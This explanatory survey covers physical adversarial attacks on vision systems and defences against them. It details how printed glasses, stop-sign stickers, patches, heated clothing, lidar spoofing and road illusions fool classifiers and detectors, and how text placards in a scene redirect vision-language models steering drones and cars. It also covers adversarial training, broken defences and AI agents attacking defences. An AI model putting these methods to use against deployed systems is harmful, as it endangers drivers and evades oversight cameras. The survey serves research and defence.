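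*Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, the announcement from MIT CSAIL, where the group worked, raises the prospect of a bomb that a classifier would label as a tomato, and claims success "no matter what angle". It also gives reasons for doubt that most of the coverage lacked: 3D printing was slow and expensive, airport scanners use X-rays, and there was no evidence that anyone was doing this in practice. The X-ray objection is serious because the attack changes only surface colour, which an X-ray image does not record. An attack on a luggage scanner would need a different sort of change to the object and a different model of how the image forms.

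The paper's language became more careful. In October the team wrote that they "definitively show" a real threat in the physical world. In the published conclusion they wrote that their results "suggest" adversarial objects are a practical concern, and in the abstract they claimed only that such objects exist, which the experiments clearly support.

### Later tests

Within months, an entry for a reproducibility challenge at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, posted on GitHub as *synthesizing robust adversarial examples*, independently tested the turtle on several other networks. It used photographs taken at a conference, from viewpoints outside the range that the team had optimised for. All the networks misclassified the turtle, apart from an insignificant share of correct answers from VGG16, an older design. This suggests that the texture transfers between networks,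 which would help an attacker without the weights. But the test was informal and covered a single object, and it counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas the original experiment's target was "rifle".

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats Kurakin's experiment with printed pages, using an iPhone 13 Pro and perturbations of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. The ordinary one-step and many-step attacks did worse than in 2016 because the printer destroyed the perturbations, and the network classified the photographed pictures correctly. The experimenters then computed the loss from the network's answers to the photographed printouts. To pass the gradient back to the digital file, they used a straight-through estimator, which treats the printer and camera as if they left the image unchanged. With this correction, accuracy on the photographs dropped to zero in many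 cases.

EOT covers a range of simulated cameras and printers, whereas this method fits the perturbation to one real printer and one real camera, so it can keep the perturbation faint. The same files worked poorly when the experimenters fed them to the network without printing them. The method also requires manual work, in this case taking 113 photographs. The printed pages were flat, so the experiment doesn't show how well a faint pattern would work on a solid object that someone turns in their hand.

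## Altered signs, glasses, clothing and patches

The turtle's makers could colour its entire surface, but most attackers cannot repaint the object that a camera will photograph. They can instead wear printed glasses, put a sticker on a road sign or hold up a sheet of card. The item they use determines how many pixels they control, which colours are possible and how much the view will vary. The optimisation changes little, since the attacker still averages a loss over many views, as in EOT, and only adds constraints to match the item.

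### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used printed eyeglass frames to attack face recognition networks, which are classifiers whose classes are people. The wearer may want the network to identify them as anyone else (dodging) or as one chosen person (impersonation).

Sharif and colleagues used a mask, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as a matrix that lets the optimiser alter only the pixels in the glasses frames. They also optimised one pattern over a set of photographs of the face, because the face's position varies between images.

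Two further terms made the pattern printable. Total variation keeps it smooth:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the value of the pattern at row $i$ and column $j$. Each term measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours in the next row and the next column. A strip of ten pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 costs 9, whereas five zeros followed by five ones cost 1. Printers and cameras blur neighbouring pixels together, so the alternating strip would come out grey while the single edge would survive.

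A printer also cannot reproduce every colour that an image file can hold. If $P$ is the set of colours it can print and $R(r)$ is the set of colours in the pattern, the non-printability score is

$$NPS = \sum_{\hat{p} \in R(r)} \; \prod_{p' \in P} |\hat{p} - p'|.$$

Suppose the printer can make only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pattern colour of 0.2 scores $0 \times 0.6 = 0$, because matching either grey exactly makes the product zero. A mid-grey of 0.5 scores $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and white scores $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The optimiser therefore moves towards colours the printer can produce.

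To impersonate person $l$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{x \in X} \text{softmaxloss}(x + r, \, l) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r),$$

where $X$ is the set of photographs and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of the two printing terms. Someone who only wants to dodge recognition raises the loss for their own name instead.

Sharif and colleagues printed the frames, cut them out and fixed them to ordinary glasses. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), wearers dodged recognition more than 80% of the time, and impersonation often worked, though its success depended on the target. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues note in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that pose, distance and lighting varied little in these tests. Such conditions are realistic for an access gate, where people stand still and face the camera, but not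 for a camera above a street.

The frames were also conspicuous. For *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif and colleagues trained one network to generate frames while a second tried to tell them from photographs of real glasses. The first network therefore learned patterns that looked like ordinary eyewear and still fooled the face recogniser. This version no longer needed a separate design for each wearer. Other researchers projected light onto the face instead, after calibrating the projector so that the pattern landed in the right place. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test of this method on 50 subjects, which fooled two open-source systems and one commercial one.

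### Stickers on a stop sign

A car approaches a road sign from constantly changing distances, in whatever light there is, and the attacker has no control over what stands behind the sign. Eykholt and colleagues designed an attack for these conditions, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, which minimises

$$\lambda \, \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\left(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)), \, y^*\right).$$

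Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $M$ is the mask and $J$ is a loss that falls as the classifier $f$ becomes more confident in the target class $y^*$. The function $T_i$ shifts and tilts the pattern to match the sign in photograph $x_i$. This method is close to EOT, except that the distribution $X^V$ includes real photographs of signs from many distances and angles as well as synthetic variations. Eykholt and colleagues argued that synthetic variations alone might miss physical effects.

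The researchers left the change visible and shaped the mask as graffiti or plain black and white blocks, because drivers are used to vandalised signs. They chose where to put the stickers by first letting the attack alter the whole sign while penalising the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation in a few sensitive areas. They then put the stickers on those areas and optimised again.

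The tests used two purpose-built sign classifiers. LISA-CNN recognises 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, which is 95.7% accurate, was trained on German signs, but with American stop signs in place of the German ones. The camera stood in 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees close up. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier correctly classified an unaltered sign from the same position. In the drive-by test, a phone filmed the sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and the classifier labelled every tenth frame. Inception-v3 was also tested on two household objects with stickers on them, at shorter distances.

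| Altered object | Classifier | Target class | Fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed stop sign, faint changes all over | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Real stop sign, graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Real stop sign, black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Real stop sign, black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
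| Printed right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Microwave with one sticker | Inception-v3 | Phone | 90% | – |
| Coffee mug with a sticker | Inception-v3 | Cash machine | 71.4% | – |

The camera's distance varied by a factor of 8 in this experiment, compared with 1.2 for the turtle, and a majority vote over the drive-by frames would have classified the sign as a speed limit. This is a much better answer to Lu and colleagues' objection about distance than the turtle was, at least for classifiers.

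The attack sometimes succeeded only narrowly, though. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with the blocks a confidence of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". A larger weakness is that the researchers cropped every sign by hand before classifying it, to match the pictures used in the optimisation. When they used roughly random crops that still contained most of the sign, targeted success fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misread the sign in 90% of cases and GTSRB-CNN in 100%.

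### A patch for any scene

The stickers fit one kind of sign, and the first glasses fitted one face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a printed patch that an attacker can put into any scene. They looked for the patch $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, t, l} \left[ \log P\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\right) \right],$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. Compared with EOT, the average now also runs over backgrounds and positions. The optimiser cannot rely on anything in a particular picture, so the patch has to work on its own.

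A classifier must give one answer for the whole picture, and the patch works by providing more evidence for the target class than the real objects provide for theirs, without disguising them. Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a sticker on it, and the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. One photograph doesn't establish a success rate, but the design matters for security because its maker can post the file online for others to print and use without any knowledge of neural networks.

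*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts the pattern on the camera instead of the object. The attacker places a dotted sticker over the lens, where it is hard to notice in the picture. The attacker does not have to touch the object but does need access to the camera.

### Why detectors are harder to fool

A car's camera images are not cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector to find the sign first. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues used data shared by Eykholt's group and found that the stickers did not fool standard detectors.

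To fool a classifier, the attacker only has to push one score above the others. YOLOv2, a common detector, typically evaluates 845 candidate boxes in each image, and many of them overlap the same object at slightly different sizes and positions. It gives each box an objectness score, which is its confidence that the box contains an object. To hide a person, the attacker has to push the score of every box that covers the person below the detection threshold, because one box above it is enough for the person to be detected. The patch also covers only part of the body, so the detector can still see the head and legs.

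Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, attack person detectors with a loss that Simen Thys and colleagues introduced in 2019:

$$L = \alpha \, L_{TV} + \max(p_{obj,1}, \, p_{obj,2}, \, \ldots, \, p_{obj,n}).$$

The first term is the total variation used for the printed glasses, weighted by $\alpha = 2.5$, and the $p_{obj}$ values are the objectness scores. The optimiser lowers the highest score until another box has a higher one, then lowers that one, and so on. Making a detector report an object that is not there is easier in this respect, since only one box has to be wrong.

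Thys and colleagues printed their patch on a flat sheet. Cloth wrinkles, so later researchers also bent the pattern at random while optimising it. Kaidi Xu and colleagues reported in 2020 that a T-shirt made this way evaded YOLOv2 with a success rate of 57% in physical tests, compared with 74% on digital images. The best earlier method achieved 18%. The shirt's wearer was still detected in a large share of frames, even though the attackers had the detector's weights.

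Distance weakens a patch further. As the image of the patch shrinks, several of its pixels merge into one, and a fine pattern of black and white turns grey. Bagley and colleagues therefore group the pixels into larger blocks of uniform colour during optimisation. They also criticise earlier studies for mostly measuring success on digital images and judging the physical effect from a few demonstrations. In their own tests, they display the patch on a screen and use life-size cardboard figures instead of people, so that they can test every design with the same pose and position.

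Flat patches also fail when the camera moves round a large object such as a car. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, describe a shift towards camouflage covering a vehicle's whole body, which attackers optimise through a differentiable graphics program in much the same way as the turtle's texture. They consider the problems of changing light and viewpoint largely solved and see transfer as the remaining problem, because camouflage that works on the detector it was built for often fails on one with an unknown design. Their remedy is to optimise against several dissimilar detectors at once and adjust the gradients so that they do not cancel each other out.

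### Infrared cameras and lidar

A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern in coloured ink is nearly invisible to it, and an attacker has to create warm and cool areas instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists small bulbs, heating elements, infrared-emitting blocks and special clothing among the materials researchers have tried. In 2022, Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues made clothing with pieces of aerogel, an insulator that blocks body heat. In physical tests, the clothing lowered the average precision of a YOLOv3 person detector, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms, by 64.6%.

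Some surveillance systems combine visible and thermal cameras. To fool both, a garment needs a pattern of colours and a pattern of temperatures, and each pattern limits the other. Dela Cruz and colleagues also describe clothing that looks harmless until the wearer switches on its heating, so an operator who tests the system against the inactive garment learns little about the active one. Near-infrared cameras, which many door locks and access gates use for face recognition, record reflected light rather than heat. Their images vary less than ordinary photographs, so people suspected that these systems were safer. *Accessorize in the Dark*, by Cohen and Sharif, tests that belief with wearable attacks.

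Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance and build a three-dimensional cloud of points, so surface colour matters little. An attacker can fire a laser at the sensor to create false points, or make an object whose shape produces misleading real ones. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues tested the laser attack on the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. Adding false points blindly did not make the software detect an obstacle, because the network that interprets the points ignored them, but optimising their arrangement raised the success rate to about 75%.

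Carmakers often combine cameras with lidar in the hope that one will correct the other. In 2021, a team that again included Cao attacked both with misshapen objects, such as a dented traffic cone, because changing an object's shape alters both the camera image and the lidar points. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the software that combines the two inputs, and the team showed with 3D-printed copies that it worked on real sensors. They also reported a 100% collision rate in a driving simulator.

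### From one frame to a working system

Most of these success rates are the share of frames or photographs in which the attack worked. A car's response depends on a sequence of frames, and the attack has to remain effective through every stage from the camera to the brakes.

A car may recognise a stop sign before a sticker on it has any effect, because the sticker covers so few pixels at a distance. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a stop sign 250 feet away is only about ten pixels across, and a sticker on it covers two or three. At 40 feet the sign is about 60 pixels across, but the car's motion can still blur the pattern.

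The effect of an attack also depends on how the product combines its frames. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames, the car takes ten frames on its approach, and each frame is independent of the others. A majority vote would almost always miss the sign. But if the car keeps a sign in memory after recognising it once, the attack has to succeed in all ten frames, which has a chance of $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. With 30 frames the chance is about 4%. The same memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear. Even if it works in only 10% of frames, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but memory still makes real signs harder to hide and false signs easier to produce.

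Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found such a memory in commercial cars and called it spatial memorization. They calculated that the success rates for making signs appear and for hiding them differ by 93.8 percentage points or more in some cases. They also found that an attack's success rate against the recognition model alone can differ by about 50 percentage points from its rate against the whole system.

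Surveillance systems and the software that follows other vehicles in traffic use trackers, which link detections across frames and give each person or vehicle an identity. When a detection is missing, a tracker can predict where the object has gone and pick it up again a moment later, so a shirt that hides its wearer in half the frames may do very little to prevent tracking. Trackers can also be attacked. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that swap two people's identities or create a track for someone who does not exist, and either error can persist after the frames that caused it.

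Yunhan Jia and colleagues exploited this persistence to attack multi-object trackers used for driving. They altered recorded video so that the detector placed a vehicle slightly to one side, and the tracker then registered the vehicle as moving that way. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time with an average of three altered frames, while attacks that only suppressed the detection succeeded at most 25% of the time. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a digital attack, so the result does not show that a roadside object could produce exactly those frames.

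The last stage is planning, where the system decides what to do. Li and colleagues stress that errors in perception lead to unsafe plans. Errors can also stop at this stage. A misread speed limit matters little if the car only displays it on the dashboard, but it matters more if the cruise control follows it. A planner that also consults a map may reject the misread limit.

### Tests on commercial cars

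*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Without access to the car's model, the team printed speed-limit signs with alterations that a driver would be less likely to notice. They reported that the signs consistently fooled the car under real driving conditions.

Other groups found cruder methods. Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed in 2019 that a few small stickers on the road could make Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, McAfee researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The Mobileye camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. A newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign.

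These successes show that particular products were vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of how often an attack from the research literature would work on a car chosen in advance. In a study presented at NDSS, a security conference, Wang and colleagues tested four commercial car models against published attacks that either hide a sign or make a false one appear. Of 30 attack combinations, 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers.

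The two combinations that worked did so reliably. Both fooled the same car model, so the average understates how well the attack works against that model. The study also does not rule out that a different pattern could fool the other three.

One likely reason for the fall is that the attackers optimised their patterns on research models, while carmakers keep theirs secret. The attacks therefore had to transfer between models, and Liu and colleagues' account of vehicle camouflage suggests that physical patterns transfer badly. Wang and colleagues treat the cars' memory of signs as another potentially major factor. Such memory makes it harder in principle to hide a sign, yet the only car that the attacks fooled had it, and the only car without it resisted every attack. Something else must have protected that car, perhaps its recognition model or its camera, but four car models are too few to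 separate the causes.

Each combination had only three runs, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. A single failed combination is therefore weak evidence, but 28 of them together are strong evidence of a large fall. The cars drove at 5 mph, so the camera got more frames than it would in traffic, which makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make one appear. The attack that Wang and colleagues tested as RP2 was the version its inventors later built for detectors, not the 2017 stickers that fooled LISA-CNN.

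These averages don't account for the fact that an attacker who wants to fool a particular model of car can buy or rent one, try many patterns in private and use only the one that works. The 2019 signs were also made without access to the model's weights, and required only a car to test them on.

### Illusions painted on the road

Some recent attacks use anamorphic images, which are distorted so that they look right only from one position. Street artists paint them on pavements to look like solid objects. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) uses them to make a car's detector report a vehicle on an empty road.

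The geometry follows from similar triangles. Suppose the camera is at height $H$ and the illusion should look like an object of height $h$ and width $w$ at distance $d$. The line from the camera over the top of the imagined object meets the road beyond it, so the painting has to extend from $d$ to that point. Its length and the width of its far edge are

$$L_g = \frac{d \, h}{H - h}, \qquad w_{far} = \frac{w \, H}{H - h}.$$

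Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the object is 1 metre tall, 1.8 metres wide and 8 metres away. The painting would be 16 metres long and 5.4 metres wide at the far end, while an American traffic lane is about 3.7 metres wide. If the top of the object is level with the camera, the line from the camera over the top of the object never meets the road, and no painting is large enough. Many cars are about 1.5 metres tall, so a full-height car is difficult to paint unless the camera is well above the road.

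Shuvo and Hossain chose the distance and size of the illusion by testing candidates on YOLOv2, then tried their choices on four other detectors. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of frames under the best conditions and in 60% to 80% under worse ones, and took effect within 6 to 10 metres of the painting. At 40 mph a car covers 8 metres in less than half a second, which leaves time for little except hard braking, and a car behind might then hit it. They also simulated connected cars that warn one another by radio, and found that false emergency messages increased the worst delays in safety updates by 68% to 89%.

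All of these results come from simulators. The perception tests used CARLA, which models the camera and the weather but not worn asphalt, tyre marks or errors in a painting many metres long. The tests also scored the detector's output frame by frame, without the tracking and planning that a commercial product would apply to it. A driver would also see the illusion from nearly the right position, although two eyes and the changing view would help them recognise it as flat.

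### Written text in a scene

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Developers have begun to use them to help robots, drones and vehicles interpret unusual scenes and decide what to do. Because these models can read text in images, an attacker may be able to fool them with written words instead of an optimised pattern. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI attached a handwritten "iPod" label to an apple. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence.

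Written words made CLIP choose a wrong label, but a model that controls a machine may also treat them as an instruction. Luis Burbano and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an attack called CHAI, which searches for effective wording and then for the colour, size and placement that make a sign work best. On recorded and simulated scenes, the signs misled a drone's tracking system in up to about 95% of cases, a driving model in about 82% and a drone looking for a place to land in about 68%. Printed signs also misdirected a small robotic car, but the attack was not shown on a road vehicle in ordinary use.

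This failure differs from that of the stickered stop sign because the model receives the placard and its operator's instructions in the same input and must determine which to follow. A passer-by can also read the placard, but knows it has no authority over the car. The attack may also transfer more easily between models, since a sentence in plain English does not depend on one network's weights. Li and colleagues point out that many vision-language models share a few image encoders, such as CLIP, so a weakness in one encoder can affect every system built on it.

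## Defences against adversarial inputs and objects

An attacker looks for the change to an input that raises a network's loss the most. The most direct defence, adversarial training, runs the same attack during training and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 along with their one-step attack. Other defences clean up the input before the network classifies it, or come with a proof that no small change can alter the answer. An operator can also leave the network as it is and check its answers against other evidence.

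### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss that a permitted attack could cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

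In the inner maximum, the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that causes the highest loss without changing any image value by more than $\epsilon$. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent stands in for it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each value change by up to 8 steps out of 255. One training step goes like this:

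1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and add a random perturbation, within the limit, to each.
2. Run seven steps of projected gradient descent on each picture, moving every value by 2 out of 255 each time, without touching the weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the attacked pictures, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The attack on the next batch then targets the updated network. Each of the seven attack steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the whole procedure takes roughly eight times as much as ordinary training.

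Training against an attack that takes a single large step would take less computation, but it fails at this size of perturbation. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way learned to handle the narrow range of examples that the one-step attack produces but had no resistance to the many-step attack. The size of the network also matters. Very small networks trained against the many-step attack assigned every picture to the same class, although ordinary training had made the same networks useful classifiers.

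The method depends on seven steps getting close to the worst perturbation. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence but not proof, because a much worse perturbation could still exist that gradient steps don't reach.

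A large CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly after standard training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step attack.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is unavoidable, using an artificial dataset much like the following one. One strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features averages only 0.03 in the label's direction, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages 300 in that direction, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes that average to −300, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time, but the shift is too small to change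 the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must therefore rely on the strong feature and be right only 95% of the time.

The weak features here are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. It is less clear that classifying photographs must involve the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since people classify them accurately without being fooled by tiny changes. But nobody has yet trained a network that avoids the trade-off.

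The usual scoreboard is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set its 186 models beside ordinary classifiers in July 2026. These are the most robust models for each test:

| Test | Largest permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
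| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Total distance" is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All four models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training. The leaderboard's newest entries are also from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with the same architecture as the MeanSparse model.

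Accuracy under attack at 8/255 has therefore risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, and the newer test is probably harder. An attacker can still make the best model misclassify about one in five of the CIFAR-10 pictures it otherwise gets right. On ordinary photographs, the ImageNet model is about as accurate as InceptionV3, the network that classified the turtle as a rifle, but much less accurate than the best classifiers of its own time.

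Comparing robust models with the best ordinary ones exaggerates how much accuracy robust training loses, because the architectures also differ. The 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, the gaps are 17.9 and 8.5 points. Bunzel had to use an approximate match for about half of all the models.

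These tests cover very small perturbations. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call this a "toy" problem and consider progress slow even there. Accuracy falls sharply as the perturbation limit grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) adds that testing a model under only one measure of distance can miss failures under another, such as those caused by large changes to a few pixels.

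Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik reported in 2020 that training against small perturbations gave only limited protection from printed glasses and from black and white stickers on stop signs. They got better results by changing the inner maximum of the training objective so that the simulated attacker could fill one rectangle of the picture with any pattern.

### Defences that hid the gradient

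Many researchers looked for defences that required less computation than adversarial training. A common idea was to process each image before classifying it, in the hope of destroying the perturbation. For example, a defence might round every image value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a value usually doesn't change the result, so the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere and a gradient attack cannot start. But raising a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. Adversarial examples still exist, and the attacker only needs another way to find them.

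Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes gradient masking. They found three mechanisms behind it and a way for an attacker to get around each one.

Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the network's answer, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the picture, the attacker can use the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the step changed nothing. This was enough for the faint printed attacks of 2024. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many iterations they still lead to an adversarial example.

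Other defences transform the input at random, for instance by resizing it and adding a border of random width. A perturbation computed for one random draw may fail on the next. EOT overcomes this without modification, because averaging over random views works equally well whether the variation comes from a moving camera or a defence. It reduced the accuracy of a random-resizing defence by Cihang Xie and colleagues to 0% on ImageNet.

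The remaining mechanism is a gradient that vanishes or explodes on its way back through a long loop of computation, such as a defence's search for the nearest "clean" picture. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by looking for adversarial pictures only among those that the loop would leave unchanged.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in each defence's paper. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack and two more had less than 10%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, one of the two defences that did not rely on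 obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Some symptoms reveal gradient masking. A many-step attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack, and an attacker who has the model's weights should succeed more often than one who does not. If either result is reversed, the gradient is probably misleading. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can turn every picture into the same grey square, so if it still fails on some pictures, it is not working properly.

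### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The general rule is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that particular defence. The attacker should know everything about how the defence works except the random numbers it draws when it runs. Testing with an unmodified standard attack only shows that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it.

A detector that flags suspicious inputs may catch nearly every example from an existing attack but still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The detector is usually another neural network with its own gradients, so the attacker can add its score to the loss and look for a perturbation that fools both networks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, largely by changing the loss to suit each one.

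It is easier to accept that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks than to test them well. A 2020 study by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, described in *AutoDojo* (2026), broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Inventors who fail to break their own defence may simply not have tried the right attack.

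Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, objects that attack and defence papers are held to unequal standards. An attack paper needs one success, often in favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and against attacks nobody has thought of yet. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited by 16 reviews of AI security. The complaint about favourable conditions is partly justified, since published attacks did badly against commercial cars. But the unequal standards are inherent in the problem, because a real attacker also needs only one method that works.

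AI agents have begun to do some of this testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave language-model agents the paper and code for each of 75 defence implementations and asked for adversarial examples that defeat them. Researchers' own, often messy, code supplied 51 of the implementations, and the other 24 were tidy versions written for a self-study course. In the paper's final conference version, the agents together broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the researchers' implementations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the researchers' implementations, while Opus 4 broke 30%.

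Breaking one implementation of a defence does not prove that the underlying method is flawed, and the models may have seen published attacks on some of these defences in training. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since done more than apply known techniques. In *Claudini* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly revised its own attack programs and produced attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Defences that remain unbroken only because few experts have time to attack them will probably be broken soon.

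### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the network's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known version for large networks is randomised smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019.

The defender adds random noise to every value of the picture, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The final answer is the class that wins most often. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of noisy copies that get the winning class, and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. No perturbation with a total distance smaller than

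$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$.

Suppose image values lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$, and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

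The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. When an attacker shifts the picture slightly, most of the noisy copies the network might receive were already possible before the shift, so the vote cannot change abruptly. The vote falls fastest when the shift points straight at a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog". In that case, a shift of 0.3 would reduce the cat vote from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 would reduce it to 50%.

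The true vote shares are unknown, so the defender estimates them from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound for $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides the object, so the network has to learn to classify pictures that look mostly like static. On ImageNet, their method gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5.

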